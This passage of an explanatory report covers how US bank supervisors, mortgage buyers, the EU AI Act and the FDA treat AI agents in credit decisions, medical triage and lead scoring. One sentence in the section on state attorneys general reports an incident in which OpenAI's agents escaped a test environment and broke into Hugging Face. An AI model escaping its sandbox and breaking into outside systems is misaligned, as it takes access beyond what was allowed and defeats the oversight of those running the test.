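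The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Reuters reported in June that the agencies were still planning the request, and they don't appear to have published it by early December.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC has since filled part of the gap for the banks it supervises. On November 4, 2026, it issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and credit decisions are the first use it lists.

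The OCC (2026) tells examiners to focus on what would happen if a system failed or someone misused it, not on how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By this standard, an agent that refuses loans would need strong controls, and so might one that only enters incomes into a formula. Examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it can contribute to risks that banks already manage, such as credit losses.

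The framework deals directly with several of the problems that agents cause for the three tests. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may adapt its model risk management to how quickly a system changes, how much its answers vary and how far it depends on models that a vendor keeps updating. The bank may also:

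- write down, before launch and after any material change, what the agent may do, which data it may use and when a person must review its work
- monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance
- decide whether a person must approve each action in advance or only watch the agent and step in when necessary

These are sensible adaptations, but the word "may" leaves nearly every decision to the bank. A bank could rerun 20 files or 2,000 and describe either as adapting to variation. The framework creates no enforceable standards, but *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

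### What examiners ask

By June, AI came up in every bank examination, according to one of Reuters' sources. Examiners asked about human oversight, vendors and their subcontractors, the protection of client data, "kill switches" and contingency plans. The Daily Record (2026) reports that they also asked whether banks could leave a vendor after a safety breach.

By October, three top US regulators, including the Fed, were asking about advanced models, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The regulators' questions included whether banks used Chinese technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

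These questions are mostly about security and control. A bank could have a kill switch, a second vendor and a person in charge, and still not know whether borrowers to whom its agent gives an 8% chance of default actually default about 8% of the time. These reports rely on a few anonymous sources and don't give complete lists of questions, so examiners may well ask about accuracy too.

### Whether banks need new rules

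The best argument for the agencies' caution is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The Daily Record's sources say that AI is developing much faster than regulators can learn about it and write rules, so supervisors are expected to rely on broad principles for now. This is a good reason to avoid rules about particular prompts or models, but a weaker objection to requiring banks to rerun a sample of decisions and report how many change, because that test would work for any version of any agent.

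Patrick Harker, president of the Philadelphia Fed until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for making sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. The three tests partly support this view. Examiners can require banks to compare an agent's outputs with outcomes and monitor it regularly, much as they would for a scoring model, but they can't expect an equally clear account of how the agent weighs the evidence.

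In a newsletter, Meghji similarly advises banks to extend their existing model risk programmes to high-risk AI, document where those programmes don't fit, and note what they do instead. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* proposes that banks accept less certainty at the start and make up for it by watching more closely afterwards, partly because agents can give different outputs for the same inputs. This makes sense for errors that a bank can see quickly, such as a misread income. It works less well for defaults, which appear late, and for good applicants whom the agent refuses.

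The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could immediately name a specific person, not just "the risk committee", who is accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

Federal officials disagree about how strictly to supervise banks. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Fed, wants lighter supervision of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). An agent that decides on loans probably wouldn't count as low-risk. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. This dispute may matter more for lending agents than the exclusion does, because even a good test achieves little if examiners can't act on a bad result.

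State supervisors have moved towards routine checks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their national association published questions, documents and risk tiers in September 2026 that examiners may use to inspect AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of which are far below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance. *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that states also oversee financial firms that aren't banks. The playbook could therefore matter to online lenders, which the OCC's framework often doesn't cover.

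A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general has asked Congress for federal oversight of AI safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). Their letter followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their request with the federal agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance, but the request and the guidance partly concern different problems. Such a law might make the underlying language models safer, but it wouldn't specify how a bank should validate a probability of default. The attorneys general also want Congress to preserve the states' power to oversee AI,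 which could affect lenders more directly.

### Conditions for selling a mortgage

Mortgage lenders also answer to the companies that buy their loans. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae buy a large share of US mortgages, including many from lenders that aren't banks and have no federal bank examiner.

Since March 2026, Freddie Mac's guide has required lenders that sell it loans to run a governance programme, with clear responsibilities and regular audits, to manage the risks of any AI they use for those loans. Unlike the April guidance, this is a condition of doing business with Freddie Mac. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also make lenders guarantee facts about the loans they sell. If an agent counts transfers from savings as income, the lender may have to buy the loan back, even if a vendor's software made the mistake. Lenders therefore have a strong reason to check what the agent enters, but much less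 reason to look for good applicants it refused, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never see those applications.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for credit assessment will be binding, unlike the US guidance, and will cover scoring models as well as agents. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems that assess only companies aren't on the high-risk list.

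The Act puts most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds a lending agent on a rented language model can therefore be the agent's provider. As provider, the bank will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system for human oversight and record events automatically. For credit, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector. Many lenders will also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

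All three US tests have rough equivalents in the Act:

| US test | Closest duties in the AI Act | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Technical documentation; suitable and representative data | The bank can't inspect most of the language model's training text |
| Outcomes analysis | Appropriate accuracy, with the measures stated in the instructions | Defaults arrive after the model has changed |
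| Ongoing monitoring | Logs, and monitoring after launch | The vendor may update the model without notice |

A system must also perform consistently throughout its life, but the Act sets no limit on the share of decisions that may change when the system is rerun. Technical standards could make this requirement more precise.

Changes to the model could be a bigger problem. The Act requires a new compliance assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A bank could plan for new model versions by specifying which tests each one must pass, but this would be difficult if the vendor updated the model without warning.

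Whether the Act exempts a hybrid arrangement may be debatable. It exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents, but not systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating their economic situation. An agent that only copies a salary from a payslip might qualify, but one that decides which deposits count as income probably wouldn't. A bank claiming the exemption would have to document its reasoning.

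### Rules for medical triage software

In the United States, triage software may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

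A triage agent could easily fail these conditions. It loses the exemption if it interprets an electrocardiogram. Even if it reads only the nurse's notes, the nurse may have just a minute or two to check its reasoning, a concern the FDA's guidance has raised about urgent decisions. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026, loosening its limits on software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate.

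The condition about reviewing the basis is especially awkward for a language model, because its stated reasons may not be the real ones.

A chatbot that tells patients whether to go to hospital doesn't qualify for this exemption, which covers only software that advises professionals. Whether the chatbot is a medical device depends largely on what the company intends it for. A company that describes its product as general health information has a better chance of staying outside the rules than one that advertises emergency triage, even if users ask both products the same questions.

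The FDA handles changing models more practically than the bank supervisors do. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with its application. The plan describes each change, the tests it must pass and its likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A triage company could use such a plan to adopt a new language model after testing it on a fixed set of cases, with a strict limit on undertriage. As with the AI Act, this works only if the company controls when the model changes.

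In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside body's approval as a medical device. The AI Act's high-risk duties for emergency triage start on the same date as those for credit. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, the Act's duties start later, on August 2, 2028, so a triage company will need to check which date applies.

### Ordinary lead scoring

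Very little of this applies to a car dealer that uses an agent to rank leads. The dealer has no bank examiner, and the AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include lead scoring. Even a bank can treat its lead-scoring model as immaterial under the April guidance, and may then need to do little more than list it and check occasionally whether it has become more important. Loan offers are a partial exception, because fair lending law still covers what a lender tells prospective applicants.

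EU data protection law lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company then has to stop. But few people know that a company has scored them.

A seller that wants to test its agent anyway can do this much more easily than a lender or a hospital. It can rank a random half of its leads with the old scoring model and the rest with the agent, then compare sales a few months later, though the vendor may have changed the language model by then.
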